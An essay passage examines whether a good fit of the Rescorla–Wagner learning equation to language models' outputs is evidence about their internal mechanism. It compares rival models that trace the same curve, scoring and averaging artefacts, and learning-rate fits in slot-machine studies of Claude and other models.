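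In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) offer a more radical alternative. They argue that a model can explain a system it hardly resembles if someone can show why the differences don't matter. Their main example, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes clearly, is a simulation in which particles move on a hexagonal grid. Real fluids have no such grid, but averaging over many of the simulated particles gives the same pattern of flow through a pipe as in a real fluid. Physicists can explain this match using renormalisation, a mathematical technique that repeatedly replaces small groups of particles with their average to reveal which details stop mattering at large scales. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) uses this account against Kaplan and Craver, with a model from neuroscience that explains without the mapping they require.

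The Rescorla–Wagner model looks like a good candidate for this treatment. Its derivation from squared error applies to very different systems, but only when they learn by changing their weights. A trained language model responding to a prompt doesn't change its weights, so someone would need a separate argument that the details of its layers make no difference to how it combines cues. Without that argument, even a good fit could be what the defence of Batterman and Rice calls "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail".

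Such an argument would also answer a different question. The philosopher Marc Lange objected that if a simple model and a real system belong to the same class, each explains the other equally well. Defenders reply that such arguments are meant to explain why a pattern appears in so many different systems, not to explain one system by another. If rats and language models both show blocking, such an argument might explain why they share it, but not how Llama produces it.

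### Effects, processes and the word "associative"

Psychologists who study learning have a similar dispute. They often use "associative learning" both for a change in behaviour and for the process they think causes it. *Associative Learning as Higher-Order Cognition* (De Houwer, Hughes and Barnes-Holmes, 2015) uses the term only for the effect, which it defines as the impact of paired events on behaviour. Under this definition, if a person comes to fear a tone because it came with a shock, that is associative learning, whatever happened inside the person. A link in memory may have grown stronger, or the person may have formed a belief, such as "the tone predicts the shock", and acted on it.

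Blocking can also come from reasoning. Suppose people learn that shrimp gives a patient a rash, and then that shrimp and peaches together give the patient the same rash. If peaches also caused rashes, the two foods together should make the rash worse or more frequent. The rash is the same, so people conclude that peaches are harmless. This reasoning works only if the cues are possible causes. In 1992, Michael Waldmann and Keith Holyoak found less blocking in people who were told that the cues were possible effects, as a substance in the blood might be the effect of a disease, though not all later work agrees. The Rescorla–Wagner equation has no term for the direction of causation, so it predicts the same blocking in both cases if the cues and outcomes are the same.

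This matters for language models because their training text contains much human reasoning about causes. A low probability of a rash after peaches would be blocking in De Houwer and colleagues' sense, but it could come from a learned pattern of causal inference in which no cue has a strength. The two kinds of theory may also be compatible, since De Houwer and colleagues suggest that a theory of beliefs concerns the information a learner has and a theory of links concerns the format that holds it.

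Dacey (2016), in *Rethinking associations in psychology*, argues that "association" is a "highly abstract filler term" for whatever causal relation connects two representations, not the name of a kind of process. Psychologists usually treat an association as a link through which one thought brings another to mind, as when people given the word "bread" readily answer "butter". In an earlier thesis, *Simple Minded* (2015), Dacey concludes that a process can show associations whatever mechanism drives it and however complex it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown similarly held two centuries ago that an association is just the sequence of thoughts, and that explaining the sequence by a link is circular.

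If Dacey is right, calling a language model an associative learner explains very little, because a system that used reasoning to link peaches to rashes would also qualify. The Rescorla–Wagner model is more specific because it gives a rule for how associative strengths change, based on a prediction error that the cues share, and a network may or may not follow that rule.

### Three systems with the same curve

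Three imaginary systems illustrate the definitions. Each receives a single cue that is always followed by the outcome, and each produces the Rescorla–Wagner curve of 0.3, 0.51, 0.657 and so on, reaching 0.942 after eight trials.

One system is a lookup table that stores one number for each trial. The summary claim is true of it, but the steps claim is false because the table never computes an error. If someone changes the fourth entry from 0.76 to 0.2, the table still gives 0.83 on the fifth trial, whereas the equation would continue from 0.2 and give 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44.

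A lookup table is a serious possibility only when the tests are narrow. Two cues can appear separately or together, with or without the outcome, which makes six kinds of trial. A table covering every sequence of sixteen trials would need $6^{16}$ entries, nearly three trillion. A system that gave the right answer on a large random sample of those sequences would almost certainly be calculating its answers. So behaviour can provide evidence about what happens inside a system, although many different calculations might fit the same answers.

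Another system follows the equation exactly but stores the strengths in a scrambled code. Suppose it has two units with activities

$$x = V_A + V_B, \qquad y = V_A - V_B.$$

When both cues appear with the outcome, $x$ rises by $0.6(1-x)$ and $y$ stays the same. When A appears alone with the outcome, both rise by $0.3\,(1 - (x+y)/2)$. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule rewritten so that $x$ is the sum of the two cues' associative strengths and $y$ is A's strength minus B's. After Kamin's two phases, $x$ is 1.00 and $y$ is 0.94, and a researcher who looked at the units one at a time could not tell that B's strength is 0.03.

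If the mapping requirement means one part per variable, this network fails it, which seems wrong. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a version that handles this case better. Neuroscientists already have to translate between the brains of different animals to compare them, and Cao and Yamins would let a model map onto a brain through the same kind of translation. They also require the model to be "runnable", meaning it includes enough of the causal structure to reproduce the behaviour. The scrambled network passes, because $V_A$ is half the sum of $x$ and $y$, and $V_B$ is half their difference.

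The translation has to be simple, though. If a network only stored a list of past trials, a sufficiently elaborate decoder could extract $V$ from the list, but only by doing the Rescorla–Wagner arithmetic itself. Egan mentions an extreme form of this worry, an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that every physical system computes every function. A researcher can guard against this problem with the decoder by editing the decoded value in the network and checking that the network's later answers change as the equation predicts.

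The remaining system computes an exact Bayesian estimate, the best possible estimate given the evidence and some starting assumptions. Its assumptions are that the strength of a cue drifts at random between trials and that each outcome is a noisy measurement of that strength. If the variance of the drift is $0.3^2/(1-0.3)$, or about 0.13, times the variance of the noise, the estimate settles into moving 30% of the way towards each new outcome. If the estimate also starts at zero with the right amount of uncertainty, it follows the Rescorla–Wagner curve exactly.

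A network could compute this estimate without updating anything, by storing all the outcomes and taking a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.3 on the latest, 0.3 × 0.7 on the one before, and so on. After eight trials the sum is again 0.942, but no part of the network has computed an error or carried a strength from one trial to the next. Erasing the third outcome after the eighth trial would lower the estimate by $0.3 \times 0.7^5$, or about 0.05, whereas a system that used the equation to update its estimate after each trial would have no record of that outcome to erase.

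The summary claim holds for this network with one cue, but not in general. When A and B first appear together and A then appears alone, an exact estimate lowers B's value, because the more A contributed to the earlier outcomes, the less B did. The equation leaves B at 0.50. This system is a more important case than the lookup table because it is closer to a real language model, whose softmax attention also keeps all the earlier tokens and averages over them.

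### The same question in reverse

Some psychologists are debating the reverse question, whether a language model can explain people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuned model predicted the choices of people whose data had been held back better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 0.64 (a geometric mean), compared with 0.57 for the specialised models.

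Centaur predicted people's choices better than several reinforcement learning models, which learn from prediction errors much as the Rescorla–Wagner model does. If the model with the best fit necessarily described the mechanism best, Centaur would be a better theory of human learning than those models. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics object that predicting people's choices doesn't show that Centaur arrives at them as people do.

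Binz and colleagues also used activity from Centaur's layers to predict brain scans of people doing a learning task. This activity predicted the scans better than activity from Llama without the fine-tuning, and much better than the variables of a traditional cognitive model. The comparison with the cognitive model is weak evidence of which is closer to the brain's procedure, because a layer of a large network gives the regression thousands of numbers and a cognitive model gives it only a few. The improvement over Llama is more interesting, since the two networks are the same size. It suggests that training on choices made the information in Centaur's layers more like that in the brain, but not that the two use it in the same way.

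### When prediction is enough

An instrumentalist would reply that a scientific model is a tool for prediction, so it doesn't matter whether its variables are real. Psychology has a respectable tradition along these lines. De Houwer and colleagues describe researchers who study how the environment changes behaviour, leave mental processes aside, and look for precise principles that apply to many kinds of behaviour.

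The instrumentalist is right for some purposes. A company that runs one language model on prompts in a fixed format may want to know how much bad text the prompts can contain before the answers become unacceptable. It can find this out from a curve fitted to that model and format. It could also use a table of measured scores, and the equation's only advantage over the table is that it estimates the scores between measurements.

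A model can sometimes predict behaviour on new tasks even when nobody knows the mechanism. Centaur's training data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. On a three-option task, Centaur's average log loss (lower is better) was 0.42. The specialised cognitive model scored 0.98, not far below the 1.10 for random guessing. So a model with clearly stated steps can generalise worse than an opaque one. But the evidence that Centaur generalises comes from tests on tasks unlike those in its training, whereas Wang and colleagues report a close match for their equation only on prompts about car rental.

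New prompts are already a problem for that equation because it uses the number of passages as an input, and Liu and colleagues changed models' answers just by dividing the same words into more records. Predicting the effect of a new format requires knowing what the network treats as a separate piece of evidence, which the fitted curve doesn't show.

Researchers also could not have used coefficients fitted before RW-Steering to predict how much that fine-tuning would improve Qwen2's answers. They can refit the equation afterwards, but then they are summarising new data. If they knew which parts of the network carried the strengths, they could check whether training had changed the strengths or only how the network used them to answer.

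Predictions about other architectures are the least secure. Some language models compress the text so far into a state of fixed size instead of keeping every earlier token available. Such a model could have the same learning curve as one with softmax attention but respond differently when a prompt ends by saying the third patient's record was a mistake. A network that stores every outcome can leave the third one out of its average, but if it has kept only a running strength, it can't work out how much to subtract.

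## Why a good fit is weak evidence of mechanism

The lookup table, the scrambled network and the Bayesian estimator all trace the same curve for a single cue, but only the scrambled network gets there by the Rescorla–Wagner equation. Someone who sees that curve in a language model's outputs and concludes that the equation is at work inside needs a reason to think the language model isn't more like the other two. For prompts that mix good and bad passages, the argument from fit to mechanism goes like this:

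1. If the network runs on the equation, the influence of bad text will rise quickly with the first few bad passages and then level off.
2. The influence of bad text does rise quickly and then level off.
3. If the network worked in some other way, this curve would be unlikely.
4. So the network probably runs on the equation.

We can grant that the altered equation of Wang and colleagues predicts the curve, and that their data roughly show the early part of it. Almost everything then depends on whether other mechanisms would be unlikely to produce the same curve. Bayes' theorem shows how much. If *M* is the hypothesis that the network runs on the equation and *C* is the curve, then

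$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)}.$$

Suppose someone is 10% confident that the equation describes the mechanism, and is certain that such a mechanism would produce the curve. If other mechanisms would produce the curve only 5% of the time, seeing it should raise this person's confidence to 69%. If they would produce it 80% of the time, confidence should rise only to 12%, even though the data and the closeness of the fit are the same.

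### What a theory has to exclude

Psychologists debated this problem in their own models long before anyone fitted one to a language model's behavior. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that it is a mistake to believe a theory because it closely fits data. They said readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out what the theory can't fit, and whether any other result was likely.

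The fit to the car rental probabilities does badly on all three. With its rate left free, the fitted equation can match a curve that reaches only 0.18 after twenty passages (a rate of 0.01) or one that reaches 0.9 after the first (a rate of 0.9). It does exclude some results, such as an S-shaped curve. A reader who has only a graph can't judge how firmly the data exclude a slightly different shape. And a rising curve that flattens near the top was among the most likely results whatever the mechanism, because a probability can't exceed one and nobody would have expected a company's probability to fall as it ran more of the ads.

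Roberts and Pashler added that they knew of no lasting theory whose first support came from good fits alone. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied with six examples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's account of the planets. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler found various flaws in the three psychological examples. They accepted Kepler's theory as good science but not as a counterexample, because it was clear what the theory ruled out and therefore that the observations might have contradicted it. Their position is thus less radical than it sounds, since it allows a good fit to be strong evidence once people know what would have failed to fit.

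In 2015, Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring a model's flexibility as the proportion of all possible data patterns it can predict. A fit by a less flexible model would then be more persuasive. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) argue in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* that the measure isn't reliable for judging how persuasive a fit is.

How impressive a theory's fit is depends on how many of the plausible patterns the theory excludes, and that depends on the rival theories. Counting all possible patterns would be misleading. If we round each of the twenty probabilities in the twenty-passage curve to the nearest tenth, fewer than one in 20 trillion of the possible sequences never decrease. The prediction that more bad text never has less influence therefore excludes nearly every possible pattern, yet nobody would find its success impressive.

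### A weighted average with the same curve

Suppose a language model gives each bad passage five times the weight of a good one, perhaps because bad passages are more vivid, and simply averages over everything in the prompt. With *n* bad passages out of twenty, the share of the output that follows the bad text is

$$\frac{5n}{5n + (20 - n)}.$$

This formula contains no learning, no outcome and no prediction error. Softmax attention could produce it if the tokens of bad passages had a score 1.61 higher than those of good passages of the same length, because exponentiating 1.61 gives 5. With a rate of 0.2, the fitted equation gives $1 - 0.8^n$ instead. The two are hard to tell apart:

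| Bad passages out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Fitted equation, rate 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Rescorla–Wagner equation closes 20% of the remaining gap with every passage. The weighted average does not use a fixed percentage, but each of the first fifteen passages closes between 15% and 21% of the remaining gap. Over prompts with one to nineteen bad passages, the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.99. A researcher could therefore fit the equation to a network that only takes averages and report an excellent fit.

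The gap is widest at eight bad passages, where the values are 0.77 and 0.83. If each answer either follows the bad text or doesn't, a test needs the fewest answers with ten bad passages. About 280 independent answers would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With one bad passage, where the steep early rise is most striking, the same test would need about 18,000.

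Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the rate is exactly 0.2. In practice researchers estimate the rate from the data, and a rate of 0.18 keeps the two curves within 0.03 of each other everywhere. If researchers had used earlier data to set the rate at 0.18, the test at ten bad passages would need about 1,200 answers.

A researcher can often avoid this sampling noise by reading a language model's probabilities directly. But a real network is unlikely to follow either formula to the second decimal place, and scoring adds more error. GPT-4o's and the human raters' scores for the cleanliness of Gemma-2's answers differed by more than twice the widest gap between the curves.

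Changing the experiment would be better than collecting more of the same data. With five bad passages among a hundred, the weighted average gives the bad passages a share of 0.21, because the good passages now outnumber them nineteen to one. The fitted equation counts only bad passages, so it still gives 0.67. About ten answers would be enough to distinguish between the two predictions.

The equation can fit either result unless researchers define a trial beforehand. A defender of the equation could argue that a trial is one-twentieth of the prompt rather than one passage. Five passages in a hundred would then be a single trial, and the prediction would drop to 0.20, close to the weighted average. This definition may be correct, but choosing it after seeing the result is the kind of flexibility that worried Roberts and Pashler.

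Some models make exactly the same predictions, so more data of the same kind can't tell them apart. In one type of memory experiment, people say how sure they are that a word was on an earlier list. The usual model assumes that each word produces some strength of memory, that these strengths follow a bell curve, and that people say yes when the strength passes a cutoff. Wixted (2010) notes that exponentiating all the strengths turns the bell curve into a very lopsided distribution, but the model fits the data exactly as well as before. Exponentiating keeps the strengths in the same order, so the same words pass the cutoff once it is exponentiated too.

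### An exact match with Bayesian updating

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has an exact equivalent of this kind. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to choose between two buttons over ten blocks of 30 trials. In each block, one button won with a fixed probability *s* and the other with probability 1 − *s*. A win on the right-hand button and a loss on the left-hand one are therefore equally strong evidence that the right-hand button is better.

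A Bayesian who starts out treating every value of *s* as equally likely only has to count. If *a* of the first *m* trials favoured the right-hand button, the estimate of its payoff probability is $(a+1)/(m+2)$. Ostwald and colleagues prove that an error-correcting rule gives the same number after every possible history:

$$\hat{s}_m = \hat{s}_{m-1} + \frac{1}{m+2}\,(r_m - \hat{s}_{m-1}).$$

Here $r_m$ is 1 if trial *m* favoured the right-hand button and 0 if it didn't, and the estimate starts at 0.5. Over two trials in favour and then one against, the rule moves the estimate to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.60. The count gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), which is also 0.60. The rule is unusual only in that its learning rate shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 and so on, so applying it requires keeping track of the number of trials.

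No number of button presses could show whether a person keeps counts or corrects errors with a shrinking learning rate, because the two procedures make the same choices. Behaviour could still count against the more common version of the rule, in which the learning rate stays fixed. Ostwald and colleagues compared this fixed-rate rule with a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model described 44 of the 60 people better, and the fixed-rate rule described the other 16 better. But the Bayesian model could equally be called an error-correcting rule with a shrinking rate, so the comparison can't tell counting from error correction. The task also had only one quantity to learn, so it couldn't test whether cues share an error.

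The same ambiguity arises when a prompt repeats the line about shrimp and a rash. The count gives values of 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83, which rise quickly and then level off. A language model could produce these values by tallying the lines.

Researchers have also fitted Bayesian models directly to language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out behaviour that followed S-shaped curves. That correlation alone is no better evidence of mechanism than the 0.99 correlation between the weighted average and the fitted equation.

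### A curve that comes from the scoring

The shape can also come from how someone marks the answers. Suppose a language model writes four-sentence answers and takes each sentence from a passage chosen at random. Bad text then has exactly its fair share of influence, and 5% of the passages supply 5% of the sentences. But if the judge fails an answer as soon as any sentence contains bad material, the proportion of failed answers is

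$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{20}\right)^4.$$

For 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 bad passages, this gives 0.19, 0.34, 0.48, 0.68 and 0.94. These values are again close to the fitted equation, although the model has no bias towards bad text and nothing in it levels off before the judge is applied.

Some of the steep early drop that Wang and colleagues found could come from this effect, because cleanliness makes up half of their quality score. Researchers could test this by limiting answers to a single sentence. In the example, the proportion of failures would then rise in a straight line. If bad text does have outsized influence, the curve should stay steep. Researchers could also mark longer answers sentence by sentence and plot the proportion of bad sentences instead of bad answers.

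### Smooth averages of sudden changes

Most published learning curves are averages over many animals or people. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes warned that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, applies this warning to curves that one of its own authors had published.

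Averaging over questions that each switch abruptly can easily produce the fitted equation's curve. Suppose the language model answers each question in a test well until the number of bad passages reaches some threshold for that question, and badly from then on. If each added bad passage switches 20% of the questions still answered well, the share of bad answers across a large set of questions is $1 - 0.8^n$ after $n$ bad passages. This matches the equation exactly, even though the answer to each question changes in a single jump.

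Averaging can also turn one kind of curve into another. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows mathematically why averages of exponential curves (the Rescorla–Wagner shape for one cue) tend to look like power functions, which flatten out more slowly. The problem extends beyond learning curves. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* warns that two standard models of similarity and identification often fit averaged data very well even when they fit no individual's data.

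Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that averaging across animals had misled the study of conditioning. They examined individual animals' data from several kinds of experiment and found that responding typically appeared much more abruptly than in the group curves. On their view, an animal collects evidence until the evidence passes a threshold, then starts responding at full strength. The average looks gradual because animals reach the threshold on different trials.

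Sudden and gradual learning in individual people can produce nearly the same average curve. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, the average curves for two tasks were nearly identical. Individuals performed at chance for many trials and then suddenly learned the rule in the task that had one to discover, but they improved gradually in the task where they apparently had to memorise the items.

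But the case for sudden learning in animals is less clear than it looked in 2004. In *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Harris (2011) gave rats 360 trials in which a 30-second sound or light ended with a food pellet, and counted how often they put their heads into the food tray. An exponential curve accounted for 99% of the variance in the group average. Harris then fitted curves to 22 rats separately, using a formula flexible enough to produce almost a step. The rats took an average of 129 trials to go from 10% to 90% of their final response rate, with a range of 7 to 357.

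An exponential curve with a threshold for responding fitted the individual rats' data about as well as the flexible formula. Both accounted for only 30% of the trial-by-trial variance, because the rats' behaviour varied so much between trials. The gap between 30% and 99% suggests how much variation a group average can hide.

Harris also found that aligning and averaging records can produce a false jump. An earlier study had aligned the rats' records at the trial where each rat's responding changed most sharply, and the average then showed a big step. Harris found the same step in the Sydney rats, but also in simulated rats whose learning was perfectly gradual, with random noise added to their responses. Looking for the sharpest change picks out trials where the noise happened to go up, and aligning the records at those trials makes the noise look like learning.

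An individual animal's learning record doesn't establish the mechanism, even when it shows a sudden change. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, the group curve suggested that bees needed at least three trials to reach their full level of responding, but most of the bees that ever responded did so after a single pairing of the cue with the outcome. A Rescorla–Wagner model could still account for how well they remembered the pairing, provided that bees differed in their learning rates and ceilings.

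What an animal does can also differ from what it has learned. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials with no water available than on ordinary trials. They conclude that the mice learned the difference quickly, but that motivation and other factors delayed improvement on the ordinary trials. If so, a smooth performance curve is weak evidence of how the learning itself progressed.

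The averages that Wang and colleagues report can't show whether a typical answer shifts gradually or flips. A researcher could find out by running one question with zero to twenty bad passages and measuring the probability of the bad answer each time. Testing one item at a time is much easier with language models than with rats, because practice and fatigue don't affect the results.

With three bad passages, the fitted equation gives an average probability of 0.49. If every question follows the equation, each should have a probability near 0.49. If questions have tipping points, about half should be near 0 and half near 1. A histogram would show the difference without a search for the sharpest change, which could repeat the artefact that Harris found.

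A jump in these probabilities could still come from a gradual change in the scores behind them. If the bad answer's score starts 10 points behind the good answer's and gains one point with each passage, its probability stays below 0.02 through the sixth passage and is above 0.98 by the fourteenth. So the researcher should plot the scores as well. If the scores also jump on individual questions, a steady error-correcting rule becomes much harder to defend.

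### When a fit does support a mechanism

A good fit is useful evidence when the prediction could easily have been wrong. In Kamin's design, for example, the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts an associative strength of about 0.03 for the light, while a theory that updates each cue separately predicts 0.94. Blocking in a language model would therefore be evidence for some kind of competition between cues, although causal reasoning could also produce it.

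Exact numbers are a lot to ask of psychology, though. *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) discusses Paul Meehl's complaint that predicting only the direction of an effect changes what a test can show. The post agrees with the complaint but doesn't recommend physics-like laws, since any such law of human behaviour would be a gross oversimplification. This seems right for the Rescorla–Wagner model, which already fails on latent inhibition in rats. With enough data, an experimenter would reject the exact equation for any real animal or network. It makes more sense to test the model where its predictions differ widely from its rivals', as with the predictions of 0.67 and 0.21 for five bad passages among a hundred.

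Those places will usually lie outside the conditions used for the original fit. Wang and colleagues tested their equation on separate prompts, but these had the same format as the prompts they fitted it to, and a weighted average would presumably have generalized just as well. Holding out a whole condition, such as a longer prompt or a new order of training, is a much harder test.

A good fit is also stronger evidence of mechanism if the numbers estimated in one condition have to fit another. Harris ran a second experiment in which food followed one cue every time and another cue only one time in three. If a rat has a threshold for responding, it is a property of the rat, so the same threshold should fit the curves for both cues. The equation also predicts that the second cue's strength will level off at a third of $\lambda$ if the rat learns equally fast from food and from its absence, because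 at that point the gains on one trial in three balance the losses on the other two.

Harris reports that these comparisons also supported learning by error correction. But they don't support the Rescorla–Wagner model specifically, because Mackintosh's theory and several others also use an error term for a single cue. A good overall fit also doesn't guarantee that the model's parameters mean anything. When Ostwald and colleagues simulated data with known learning rates, they could recover those rates only when they were fairly low.

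Finally, a model should beat specific rivals that have also been fitted to the data. The button study is a good example. Before analysing any human choices, Ostwald and colleagues generated artificial data from each model and checked that their method picked the model that had produced them. It usually did, unless the simulated choices were very noisy. Without this check, one model may win only because the comparison is biased towards it. A model can also beat its rivals and still fail to match what people do. Their Bayesian model beat the fixed-rate rule for most people, but the simulated learners chose the better button more often than real people did in the first few trials and less often after the tenth.

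A researcher can also write down the models, the conditions and the scoring rule before running anything. Lee and colleagues (2019) recommend this kind of preregistration for cognitive modelling, to limit both hidden flexibility in the analysis and hypotheses made up after seeing the results. For the mixed prompts, the researcher would state in advance what counts as a trial, what number each model predicts for five bad passages among a hundred, and which result would count against the equation.

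## Whether fitted learning rates measure anything inside the model

Other researchers have a language model play slot machines, find the Rescorla–Wagner learning rates that best match its choices, and treat those rates as its traits. They consider a language model optimistic if it has a high rate for wins and a low rate for losses. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have found several ways it can mislead.

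### One machine at a time

The equation in these studies is

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,[\,r_t - V_t(a)\,]$$

where $V_t(a)$ is the value of machine *a* on trial *t*, $r_t$ is the payout and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A softmax rule turns the values into choices:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V_t(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta V_t(k)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the 1972 equation. The player picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and nearly always picks the machine with the higher value when $\beta$ is high.

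This version shares the 1972 model's name but lacks its most important feature, an error based on the summed values of all the cues present. Its error uses only the value of the machine just played. In these tasks, two machines are never played for a joint payout, so cues cannot compete, and even a perfect fit would be no evidence of a shared error. The studies can only test the more modest idea that the language model keeps a value for each machine and revises it by a fraction of the error.

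### Claude's unequal learning rates

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave such a task to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chose between two machines on every visit. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying 50 cents, and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all the earlier plays and payouts. The researchers ran this 96-choice game 50 times.

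An equation with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted Claude's choices better than one with a single rate. The rates averaged 0.87 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.10 for those that were worse. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win raises a machine's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.94, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. People show a milder form of the same asymmetry.

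When the prompt included what the machine Claude had not chosen would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and the fitted learning rate was higher for losses than for wins. Schubert and colleagues call this a confirmation bias, because both patterns give more weight to evidence that Claude chose well. In another experiment, some lines of the prompt described someone else playing a machine. A single learning rate was enough to fit those lines, while Claude's own choices had rates of 0.35 and 0.08.

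Schubert and colleagues suggest that the bias may be rational, because the same three patterns appeared in small transformers they trained from scratch to earn as much as possible on these tasks. But an ideal player of such machines gives wins and losses equal weight, because it only has to count them. As in the button task of Ostwald and colleagues, counting is equivalent to correcting errors with a shrinking learning rate. A player who stays with a winning machine gets its largest good surprises early, when its estimate of the machine's value is still low, and many of its largest bad surprises later. Fitting an equation with fixed rates could therefore give a higher learning rate for wins than for losses even if the player only counts.

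The inverse temperature $\beta$ is also hard to interpret here. Schubert and colleagues set Claude's sampling temperature to zero, so it gave its most probable answer every time. The fitted $\beta$ therefore mostly reflects how far Claude's choices depart, for whatever reason, from what the values alone would predict, and can't measure randomness in how Claude picked an answer.

### Values that depend on the neighbouring machine

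In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested whether language models judge a slot machine by what it pays or by how it compares with the machine it is paired with. They ran 1,200 games with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral across five tasks. In one task, the machines came in fixed pairs that paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, and so on, and the prompt reported the payouts of both machines in a pair. The model then chose between machines from different pairs. A model that had learned the payouts would prefer the $21 machine to the $18 one, while a model that had learned only which machine won its pair would prefer the $18 one.

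In this task, an ideal player would choose the machine with the better record within its pair 62.5% of the time. The language models did so 72% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt also spelled out the comparison between the two payouts. Across all five tasks, adding these comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairs from 77% to 73%.

This evidence is stronger than a learning rate because the bias is visible in the choices before anyone fits an equation. But the bias could also come from habit, since a successful player chooses the better machine in a pair most often, and a habit of choosing it would favour the same machines. Hayes and colleagues found that an equation without relative values could reproduce part of the bias, though not its full size, if it had unequal learning rates, which make a player repeat earlier choices.

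They also looked inside Gemma-7B, a Google model without chat training. With the ordinary prompt, 3% of the units in its last layer had activity related to the difference in relative value between the machines on offer. With the added comparisons, this rose to 72%, while the share related to the difference in actual payouts fell from 19% to 2%. The network therefore contained information about relative value, but the prompt had supplied the comparisons in words, and a correlation with value doesn't show that the network arrived at the value by correcting errors.

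### Newer models that rarely switch

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, March 2026) reported a simpler experiment with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model chose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in a row to find gold. With the most predictable sampling settings, the models switched planets after only 1% to 10% of their failures. They almost always began with X, and when both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, they often stayed with whichever had yielded gold early on.

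The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equally good. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

However, an equation with these parameters shouldn't produce such stubborn behaviour. If a payout counts as 1, a planet that pays a quarter of the time is worth about 0.25, or about 0.21 just after a failure. Even if the other planet is worth zero, an inverse temperature of 5 gives a 74% chance of staying, so the player should switch after about a quarter of its failures. With equally good planets and the most predictable settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of failures.

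Either a much higher inverse temperature or a simple tendency to repeat choices would remove this mismatch. Wang, Ward and Zhang treat the ceiling as a real property of the models when they report the fit, but later list repetition and a wrongly specified equation among the open questions.

The estimates also vary too much to be fixed traits. Claude's rate for good surprises was 0.87 in one task and 0.35 in another. For the newer models, the rates rose to between 0.17 and 0.33 when one planet was clearly better. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* describes the same problem in psychologists' studies of people. A learning rate may still usefully describe a language model in one task, but researchers can't assume it will carry over to another.

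### How repetition becomes optimism

In 2018 the psychologist Kentaro Katahira pointed out that a tendency to repeat choices can look like unequal learning from wins and losses. For example, a player might choose between two machines and learn from wins and losses at the same rate, 0.5. Both machines start with a value of 0.5, and the inverse temperature is 3. After a win on machine A, its value rises to 0.75, and the player chooses it again with a probability of 0.68. After a loss, its value falls to 0.25, and the probability is 0.32.

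A player might also have a habit of repeating its last choice. In the softmax rule, this habit could add 0.5 to the score of the machine the player chose last, regardless of what that machine paid. The player would then be more likely to repeat its choice after both wins and losses. A researcher who leaves the habit out of the equation has to explain the extra repetition through learning. Because the player often stays after wins and losses alike, good outcomes seem to have a large effect on its choices and bad outcomes a small one.

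| Player | Chance of repeating after a win | Chance of repeating after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rates of 0.5, no habit | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Equal rates of 0.5, with the habit | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Rates of 0.83 and 0.17, no habit | 0.78 | 0.44 |

After one trial, the player with the habit is indistinguishable from an optimist with rates of 0.83 and 0.17, which are close to Claude's.

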